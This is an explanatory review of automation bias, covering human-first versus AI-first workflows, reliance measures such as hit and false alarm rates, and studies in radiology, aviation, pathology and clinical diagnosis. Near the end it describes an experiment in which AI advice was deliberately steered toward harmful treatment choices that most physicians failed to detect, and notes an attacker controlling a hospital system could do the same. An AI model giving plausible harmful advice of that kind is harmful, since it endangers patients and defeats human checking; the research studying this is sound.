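# Automation bias and the use of AI as a second opinion after human first decisions

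## What is automation bias, and what does it mean to ask AI for a second opinion?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it among pilots in the 1990s and now study it wherever people make decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), especially in medicine. One proposed remedy is for the person to make and record a decision before seeing the AI's answer, which then serves as a second opinion.

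Reading brain scans is one task where the order might matter. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to check twenty scans of the arteries in the head for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. Commercial AI software had already marked suspicious spots, and on ten of the scans at least one mark was wrong. For instance, the software had marked a harmless loop in a vessel or an infundibulum, a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the marks and once without.

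### One scan, three workflows

In an AI-first workflow, a person sees the AI's answer before or while forming a judgement. Kim and colleagues used this workflow when they instructed readers to look at the software's marks before the original images. In some scans, the software had wrongly marked an infundibulum, a harmless vessel feature, as an aneurysm. Without the marks, the three residents, doctors still training as radiologists, rated these vessels "certainly" free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. With the marks, they did so in 7 of 30. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of these findings with the software, compared with 9 without it. The three most experienced readers gave the "certainly" rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

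Now suppose the software hides its marks until the resident has read the plain images and recorded a rating. The resident records that the vessel is clean, then sees the mark and may revise the rating or keep it. This is a human-first workflow. The required first decision is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer. Going by the 19 readings out of 30, a resident would often have recorded a confident, correct rating before seeing the wrong mark. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the resident would then keep that rating.

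In a third arrangement, the resident and the software judge the scan independently, without seeing each other's answers, and the resident has no chance to revise. Somebody then has to combine the two judgements. Under one rule, the hybrid confirmation tree, a decision is accepted if the human and the AI agree, and a second person is consulted if they differ. Here the resident has rated the vessel clean and the software has marked it, so another radiologist reviews the scan. The second person's workload depends on the disagreement rate, the share of cases in which the first person's decision and the AI's differ.

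Double reading is an all-human version of this, in which two radiologists judge the same image and follow a procedure for settling disagreements. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes how AI could fit into that system. It could replace one of the two readers, sort examinations beforehand by the likelihood of cancer, or assist the radiologist before the decision to flag an abnormality. The last option is the AI-first workflow again, and it involves the most contact between radiologist and AI.

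### What counts as an error, and what counts as bias

The resident who orders a follow-up scan for a harmless widening has made a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from an automated system. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment on this kind of error by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined mammograms with and without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 39% with the AI and 71% without it, and they spent slightly less time looking at these images when using it.

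Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. A reader who always overruled the software would avoid automation bias but might still read scans less accurately. The residents studied by Kim and colleagues found 69% of the real aneurysms when working alone and all of them with the software. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, point to a separate literature on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes discount its advice even where it demonstrably outperforms them. Any measure of reliance therefore has to count both how often people switch to AI advice that is right (the hit rate) and how often they switch to advice that is wrong (the false alarm rate).

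Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first answer one has seen or formed. In an AI-first workflow, people may anchor on the AI's answer. Having them decide first could lead them to anchor on their own answer instead. For example, a resident who has committed to a wrong rating may defend it even when the AI's mark is correct.

Following wrong advice is automation bias, according to Jovchevski and colleagues, only if evidence against the advice was within the person's reach. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree, but not if there is nothing to check the instruction against. They also exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload. That seems right for assigning blame, but when a hospital or an office uses AI to justify giving each person more cases, the resulting mistakes do the same harm whether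 or not they count as bias.

Within the bias proper, they distinguish a weak form, in which the person never consults the contradicting evidence, from a strong form, in which the person knows of the evidence and defers to the machine anyway. Deciding first directly addresses the weak form, because the resident has to look at the vessel. It helps much less with the strong form, because a resident who thinks the software is more accurate can look carefully, record a correct rating, see the software's mark and then change the rating.

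### From the control room to the cockpit

The worry predates the term "automation bias". In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described process plants and flight decks where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that these remaining tasks are harder than they look. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who takes over in an emergency is likely to be rusty when the situation requires more skill than usual.

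Asking the operator to check the system is also odd, because the owners installed automatic control to do the job better than the operator. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person monitoring it can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A radiologist with the scan on the screen and time to study it is better placed than Bainbridge's operator, but that advantage shrinks as the software becomes more accurate than the radiologist.

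Aviation researchers measured the problem in the following decade. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 study by Kathleen Mosier and others in which an automated checklist, during a simulated engine fire, wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots complied, while a quarter of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then tested pilots from modern "glass" cockpits, which are built around electronic displays. They gave automation bias its standard definition, the errors of omission and commission that follow when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. In that study, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

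Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a study in which pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, but they later wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

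None of this showed whether people would have missed the same problems without automation. Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick answered that question in an experiment published in 1999, with 80 undergraduates and a basic flight simulator. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed another when one of four gauges entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and displayed the action to take. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

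The aid worked properly on 88 of the 100 events, stayed blank on six, and on the other six displayed an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses on the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
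| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed every one. The group with the aid still did better overall, because their roughly eleven additional correct responses on ordinary events outweighed the six or so they lost on the twelve events where the aid failed. With a less reliable aid, they could easily have done worse than the group without one. Both groups rated the task equally difficult and reported equal effort, and the aid did not improve steering.

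Why people behave this way is still debated. One explanation is that they save mental effort by relying on the automated cue instead of checking for themselves. Another is that they trust the machine more than its record warrants. The 1999 data offer some support for each. Students with the aid believed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, which is hard to reconcile with excessive trust in its reliability. But students who thought the aid made their responses more accurate, or felt it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring, made more errors. Aviation Today reported that Skitka also likened the effect to social loafing, in which people put in less effort when others share the task.

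Skitka's group then tested several fixes with 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and training people that they must verify made no difference to either kind of error. Training that described the two errors and how they arise cut commission errors from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but omission errors did not change. The participants were students in a simulator, doing a task they had just learned, so this evidence is limited. Still, if telling people to check achieves so little, it makes sense to look for a way of working in which they cannot avoid checking.

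### The check and the saving

Organisations that pair a person with an AI system usually want the person to catch the machine's errors. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias erodes the user's ability to meaningfully control the system. A human check that has become routine approval is arguably worse than none, because everyone else assumes that someone is looking for errors. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by several radiology societies, describes the hope that human and machine will each detect the other's mistakes, but notes that recent studies call it into question.

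They also want to save time, which is pressing in radiology because of the shortage of readers. Kim and colleagues found that mean reading time fell by about a quarter with the software, from 179 seconds to 136. Residents saved the most time, 64 seconds a scan, and the wrong marks also swayed them the most.

Deciding first might protect the check, because the person studies the evidence and commits to a view before the AI's answer can take the place of looking. But it also threatens the time saving, because the person has already spent the 179 seconds when the AI's answer arrives, and comparing the two answers takes more time. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer aid made the whole system perform worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. How much of the saving an organisation could keep by asking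 for a first decision only on some cases is an economic question as much as a psychological one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes automation bias as over-relying on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. According to the report, the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. In a randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had more favourable attitudes toward AI.

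Bengio and colleagues report that making people think slowly and deliberately can counteract anchoring on the first suggestion, which is the basic argument for having people decide before they see the AI's answer. They also caution that making people do tasks without AI could limit its benefits and run against users' own incentives, since people often delegate work to it because that is convenient. Those incentives would remain even if a hospital required a first decision. Bainbridge noted that plants used to make operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention to a steady process, but that operators could write down numbers without noticing what they were. A radiologist with a long worklist could likewise enter a first rating without much thought, to get to the AI's rating.

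## How can researchers tell whether someone relied on the AI too much or too little?

When a radiologist reports an aneurysm that the software has also marked, the radiologist may have followed the mark, or may have seen the bulge unaided and would have reported it anyway. The report is the same either way, so agreement with the AI doesn't by itself show whether the radiologist relied on it.

The same goes for wrong answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, defines over-reliance as being wrong on a question where the AI was also wrong. This includes people who would have been wrong anyway, so even the control group, which saw no AI suggestions, had an over-reliance rate. Researchers therefore need to compare the groups to tell whether the AI misled anyone. People who saw suggestions had significantly higher rates than the control group, so the wrong suggestions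 evidently misled some of them.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Ten of them looked only at the advice and the final answer. This method counts someone as over-relying if they start with a wrong answer, get the same wrong answer from the AI and keep it, even though the AI didn't change their answer.

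### Recording a first decision

Psychologists who study advice between people solved this problem with what they call the judge-advisor system. A "judge" decides, hears from an "advisor" and then decides again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, applied the method to AI. On a yes-or-no question, the first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the AI agrees with the first decision, and Schemmer and colleagues set these aside because there is no way to observe reliance when the person has nothing to switch to. That leaves four outcomes:

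| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect reliance on oneself (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on oneself |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect reliance on the AI (overreliance) |

The agreements they set aside can still do harm, because a person may be harder to correct after an AI confirms their wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help, and when one AI had confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. Questions with more than two possible answers also complicate this, because the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong.

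### Switch rate, hit rate and false alarm rate

The simplest measure is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Researchers can calculate it without knowing the correct answer, so it also works for questions that have none. In an experiment described in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), for example, an AI assistant argued that a budget recommended by experts was too high, and researchers counted a change from approving the budget to rejecting it as following the advice.

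When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far the person moves towards the AI's figure:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

A valuer who puts a house at £200,000, sees an AI estimate of £240,000 and settles on £210,000 has moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's figure, which gives a weight of advice of 0.25. This is the only one of the usual measures that can be extended beyond discrete choices, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025).

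Neither measure separates good switches from bad ones. For that we need the hit rate and the false alarm rate, each with its own denominator:

- Hit rate (HR) = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right
- False alarm rate (FAR) = switches to wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants classified each review, saw the AI's verdict and could then revise their answer. Those who saw only the verdict switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. They switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, but only the first figure was significantly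 different from the other group's.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, converts the two rates into two separate measures. Discrimination (d′) is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Response bias (c) is the general tendency to accept or reject advice, regardless of its quality.

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the person switches equally often for right and wrong advice. A positive c means the person tends to reject advice, and a negative c means they tend to accept it. The rates from the hotel reviews give a d′ of about 0.04 without the highlighted words and 0.23 with them. Both are very low compared with the d′ of about 2 for someone who accepted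 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice.

### How accurate is a second opinion?

These rates determine how often the final decision is right. Call the person's accuracy alone pH and the AI's accuracy pAI. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees, the final decision is right in three situations: both were right from the start, the person was right and rejected wrong advice, or the person was wrong and accepted right advice. If the two also make their errors independently, the probabilities multiply:

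accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)pAI·HR

Take a person who is right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time. For the two rates, use a hit rate of 0.34 and a false alarm rate of 0.20, the averages that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated from ten datasets while testing the hybrid confirmation tree. Out of 1,000 cases:

- Both are right in 600, and the person keeps the answer.
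- The person is right and the AI wrong in 150. The person holds firm in 120 and switches to the wrong answer in 30.
- The person is wrong and the AI right in 200. The person switches to the right answer in 68 and misses the chance in 132.
- Both are wrong in 50.

The final decision is right in 600 + 120 + 68 = 788 cases, or 78.8%. That is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Rearranging the formula shows where the gain comes from:

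accuracy = pH + (1 − pH)pAI·HR − pH(1 − pAI)·FAR

The person starts at 750 correct answers, gains 68 and loses 30. Changing the two rates gives the following results.

| How the person responds to disagreement | HR | FAR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 75.0% |
| Switches equally often for right and wrong advice | 0.34 | 0.34 | 76.7% |
| Average rates from the ten datasets | 0.34 | 0.20 | 78.8% |
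| Rejects more wrong advice | 0.34 | 0.10 | 80.3% |
| Accepts more right advice | 0.44 | 0.20 | 80.8% |
| Always switches | 1 | 1 | 80.0% |
| Switches only when the AI is right | 1 | 0 | 95.0% |

Raising the hit rate by ten points helps slightly more than cutting the false alarm rate by ten points, because the AI is right in more of the disagreements than the person is. The difference grows as the AI improves. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the switching rates stay the same, final accuracy is about 81%, nine points below the AI's accuracy alone. Most of the person's errors then come from ignoring good advice.

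The person's d′ in this example is 0.43 and c is 0.63, so they discriminate poorly and lean towards rejecting advice. If they accepted more advice without getting better at telling good from bad, their accuracy could reach at most 81.1%, at a hit rate of about 0.81 and a false alarm rate of about 0.68. They would then give up about two thirds of the correct decisions that the AI contradicted. That would alarm anyone checking for automation bias, yet it is the most accurate policy available to a person who discriminates this badly. Lowering overreliance can therefore conflict with raising accuracy.

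The formula somewhat overestimates the benefit of a second opinion, because the same cases are often hard for both people and AI systems. If the person and the AI were both wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases instead of 50, with each one's accuracy unchanged, they would disagree less often and the second opinion would add 31 correct answers instead of 38.

### Too much, compared with what?

The person in this example accepts a fifth of the wrong advice that contradicts them but also does worse than the AI alone, so it is unclear whether they rely on it too much or too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definitions of reliance lead to contradictions in such cases. A team that does worse than its AI should presumably have followed it more, but researchers who count errors often conclude that the main problem was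 accepting wrong advice.

Researchers can define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then compare this with how often an ideal decision-maker would choose the AI's answer after seeing the same case, first decision and advice. A person who switches more often than the ideal decision-maker overrelies on the AI, and one who switches less often underrelies.

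In the example, the person switches in 98 of 350 disagreements, a reliance level of 28%. If we generously assume that the cases contain enough information to tell right advice from wrong every time, the ideal decision-maker would switch in 200 of the 350, or 57%, so this person relies too little. Guo and colleagues also split the lost accuracy into two parts. If the person had made the same 98 switches but only where the AI was right, accuracy would have been 84.8%. That is 10.2 points below the ideal 95%, and this is the loss from switching too rarely. Actual accuracy was 78.8%, and the further six points are the loss from switching in the wrong cases. The person could reduce the larger loss by being more willing to follow the AI, and the smaller one by judging better when its advice is right.

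Whether someone relied on the AI too much or too little also depends on how well anyone could tell its correct answers from its errors. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the two can't be told apart, however closely someone studies them, the person should always follow an AI that is better on average than they are and never follow one that is worse.

Published percentages need the same care, because researchers divide by different totals. All of these figures describe the same person and the same 1,000 cases:

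| What "overreliance" counts | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer wrong, out of all cases where the AI was wrong | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| Switched to wrong advice, out of cases where the person was right and the AI wrong (FAR) | 30 of 150 | 20% |
| Switched to wrong advice, out of all disagreements | 30 of 350 | 8.6% |
| Switched to wrong advice, out of all cases where the person was first right | 30 of 750 | 4% |

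*AI Knows Best?* uses the definition in the top row, Schemmer and colleagues use the cases in the second, and Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance with the formula in the third. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that the AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially correct. That looks much smaller than a false alarm rate of 20%, but it is a different measure, the one in the bottom row.

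### Asking for a first decision changes the behaviour

The method's main flaw is that it requires people to decide first, which is also the proposed remedy for automation bias. Of the 22 papers Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. Their review also lists cognitive forcing among the interventions that improve reliance. Most evidence on overreliance measured this way therefore comes from people who were already receiving a version of the remedy.

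Recording a first decision could lower the false alarm rate, by making people quicker to spot wrong advice, or lower the hit rate, by anchoring them on their own answer. Guo and colleagues regard part of this as an advantage, because making their own prediction stops people from anchoring solely on the AI. That seems reasonable for their purpose of comparing people with an ideal. But a hospital whose radiologists see the AI's marks first can't assume that hit and false alarm rates from two-step experiments apply to it. Outside the laboratory, people may not even make a first decision. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of conversations with ChatGPT, reports that students often come to the chatbot without an answer in mind.

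Researchers can instead estimate the first decisions from a control group. If 40% of unaided people disagree with the AI about a case, but only 30% of people who saw its advice do, the estimated switch rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. This method measures only net movement, so switches in opposite directions cancel out. Berger and colleagues used it for four of their ten datasets. For three others, they compared each person's answers with and without AI from separate sessions or phases. People decided, saw the advice and revised on the spot in only the remaining three. The averages of 0.34 and 0.20 therefore mix several workflows, and they are more useful for a worked example than for predicting the results of any one workflow.

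In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) applied signal detection to the task itself, without using first decisions. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. A "hit" meant correctly spotting a theme, not following advice. Some participants worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with an AI that gave no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say yes, with a c 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. The group that explored the evidence with the AI showed no significant change in c.

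Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias because an accuracy score would not reveal it. It is less clear whether the bias is harmful. People working alone were very reluctant to say yes (their c was 1.16), so some movement towards the middle may have been an improvement. A great advantage of the method is that researchers can use it to compare AI-first and human-first workflows on equal terms.

### Experiments with too many errors

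False alarm rates are hard to measure when the AI is good. The hotel review AI was right 86% of the time, so a person judging 16 typical reviews would have seen about two AI errors, and would have initially been right on only about one of them. Schemmer and colleagues therefore chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half. Researchers often need to do something similar. Kim and colleagues also used wrong marks on half of the scans in their aneurysm experiment.

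The selection of reviews made the plain advice appear slightly harmful. Participants who received it went from 55.5% accuracy on their own to 53.9% with the AI. Putting their switching rates into the formula with an AI that is right half the time gives 54.3%, close to what happened. With the same switching rates and the AI's usual accuracy of 86%, the formula gives about 65%, a gain of more than nine points.

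The switching rates might not stay the same either. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People rely less on a tool they have seen fail more, but five times as many failures lowered the average bid by less than a quarter. These participants also saw a summary of the failures, whereas the hotel-review participants received no feedback after two practice reviews, so they may never have realised how often the AI was wrong.

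A high AI error rate in an experiment could also make people look more vigilant than they would be at work. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling images missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. If the same is true of AI errors, people will catch a larger share of them when half the advice is wrong than when only one piece in fifty is. Lab experiments with high error rates would then understate overreliance on the accurate systems that organisations are most likely to buy.

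### What happens after the hundredth case

Most experiments last a single session, but a radiologist may use the same software for years. Trust can grow until checking stops, or fade after a run of false alerts. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials (18.6%) dealt with this kind of change. They separate four effects:

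- The immediate effect is what happens when someone gets the AI's help for the first time.
- The habituation effect is the difference between someone who has had help all along and someone getting it for the first time.
- The global effect, the sum of those two, compares having help on every case with never having it.
- The skilling effect compares people who lose the AI after a period of use with people who never had it.

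An AI could raise accuracy by five points when people first use it, then lower it by eight points as they stop checking its answers. Researchers who ran a one-afternoon trial would find a benefit, but the hospital's accuracy would end up three points lower than it was without the AI.

Many trials randomise case by case, so the same doctor sees the AI's advice for some patients and not for others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives biased estimates when exposure to the AI changes the doctor's behaviour. Earlier exposure has already influenced the doctor's unaided decisions, so they no longer show what a doctor without the AI would have done. The aided decisions may also understate how dependent a full-time user would become, because the doctor has had help only part of the time.

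One proposed design gives some people the AI throughout, never gives it to others, and has the rest start or stop using it at different times. This lets researchers estimate all four effects, but the results are noisier. Giving the AI to half the doctors and not to the rest can be more efficient for estimating the global effect, but it can't separate the other three.

Repeated exposure is a particular problem for hit and false alarm rates because it can change the first decision itself. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, an online experiment by von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, answering once before and once after seeing AI advice. One version of the AI was trained on data with too many dengue cases. After registering their study plan, the researchers noticed that using the AI repeatedly could affect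 the answers people gave before seeing its advice. Someone who has learned to answer as the AI does will disagree with it less often, and so will have fewer chances to switch to its answer. Their measured overreliance would fall even though they were repeating the AI's errors in their first decisions. To detect this, researchers would have to compare those first decisions with the answers of people who have never used the system.

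## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

In a 2012 systematic review of automation bias in health care, Goddard and colleagues suggested counting "negative consultations", cases in which a clinician has the right answer, consults the system and changes to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of that period found rates of 6% to 11%, mostly for either-or decisions such as whether to prescribe a particular drug. It also quotes a pooled estimate, credited to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, that wrong advice from decision-support software made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. If clinicians working alone would misjudge 20 cases in 100, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

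*Black Box Warning*, an article about chatbots in infectious disease medicine, describes an early study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of all cases this led to drugs the patient did not need.

In experiments since 2023, estimates of how often people follow wrong AI advice have ranged from 7% to about 80%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers chose the cases and what they counted, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how each study was designed.

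### Reading medical images

The highest figure comes from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS categories, the standard grades for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

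| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists misrated 80% of the mammograms that came with wrong advice, but they may have followed that advice less often. The scale has several categories, so some of the wrong ratings may not have matched the suggestion. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with each one, so we can't tell how many of these 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly on their own.

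The same radiologists also rejected good advice, giving a wrong rating to roughly a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion, at every level of experience. Over all 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced readers were right on about 62%, the moderately experienced on 64% and the very experienced on 71%, while the pretend AI was right on 70%. The two less experienced groups would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion.

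In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI's 12 errors in 40 cases are far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the ratings affected no patients. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists at all levels are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but it provides little evidence of how often they follow them in routine screening.

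Unlike the mammography study, the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues includes readings made without the software. Residents recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for 30 harmless findings, and the software's wrong marks accounted for 12 of those scans. Among the three board-certified radiologists with intermediate experience, "certainly not an aneurysm" ratings fell from 18 of 30 without the software to 14 with it, a change that could be due to chance.

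Some of those extra scans may reflect caution more than belief in the marks. Two of the readers told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons, even when they doubted it. The estimates are also rough because there were only nine readers and ten misleading scans.

In ordinary practice, even accurate software will make more wrong marks than right ones, because only about 2% of people have a cerebral aneurysm. Software that caught every aneurysm and wrongly marked 5% of the other scans would make 20 right marks and 49 wrong ones in 1,000 scans. If the wrong marks led to an extra MRI as often as they did among the residents, there would be about 20 needless follow-up scans, as many as there were real aneurysms. Residents who saw so many false marks might well stop trusting them. The experiment could not reveal this, and the researchers had shown the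 readers five correct marks beforehand to build their trust.

Still, the software helped overall, raising the share of aneurysms found across all nine readers from 88% to 97%, while the share of aneurysm-free patients they correctly cleared stayed at 79%. The residents' gains may have come with more false alarms, since the share of aneurysm-free patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

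Rosbach and colleagues used a real AI system that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, which laboratories need to know before running genetic tests on a tumour. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum percentage of tumour cells that one type of genetic test needs.

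In about 7% of the readings with AI, a pathologist switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong prediction. That matches the rates from Goddard's review, but it is a share of all the readings, including the many in which the AI was right or the pathologist was initially wrong. The same way of counting gives only 3% for the person in the earlier worked example, whose false alarm rate was 20%. The pathologists' false alarm rate must therefore be higher than 7%.

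Part of the 7% may also be ordinary inconsistency. Someone who estimates 27% one day might estimate 23% two weeks later without any AI advice, and no group repeated the task without AI to measure how often this happens.

The AI's estimate had nearly as much weight in the experts' final answers as their own earlier estimates, which Rosbach and colleagues describe as an anchoring effect. They also note that giving equal weight to well-meant, independent advice is generally rational, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards it. On average, estimates became more accurate with the AI. Time pressure made the experts rely on it more. They didn't give up more correct answers under time pressure, but when they did give one up, their final answer was further from the truth.

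### Diagnosing and treating patients

A wrong diagnosis from a chatbot can be harder to check than a wrong mark on a scan, where a neuroradiologist can look at the vessel. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

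Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The group given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% and the group given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Those averages understate the effect of a single piece of bad advice. If they cover all six cases, and the three unaltered cases went equally well in both groups, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Some participants also never looked at the advice, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

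A larger experiment found a bigger effect. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* (Hudes) describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians read cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar emergencies. When the researchers steered the AI's advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was not manipulated. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

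The 49.4% figure is more relevant to sabotage than to ordinary mistakes, because an AI system that errs by accident will sometimes suggest something absurd, whereas a person designing harmful advice can make it plausible every time. An attacker who gained control of a hospital's system could do the same, so the figure is still useful.

Misleading AI explanations can harm novices more than correct ones help them. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*), misleading AI explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

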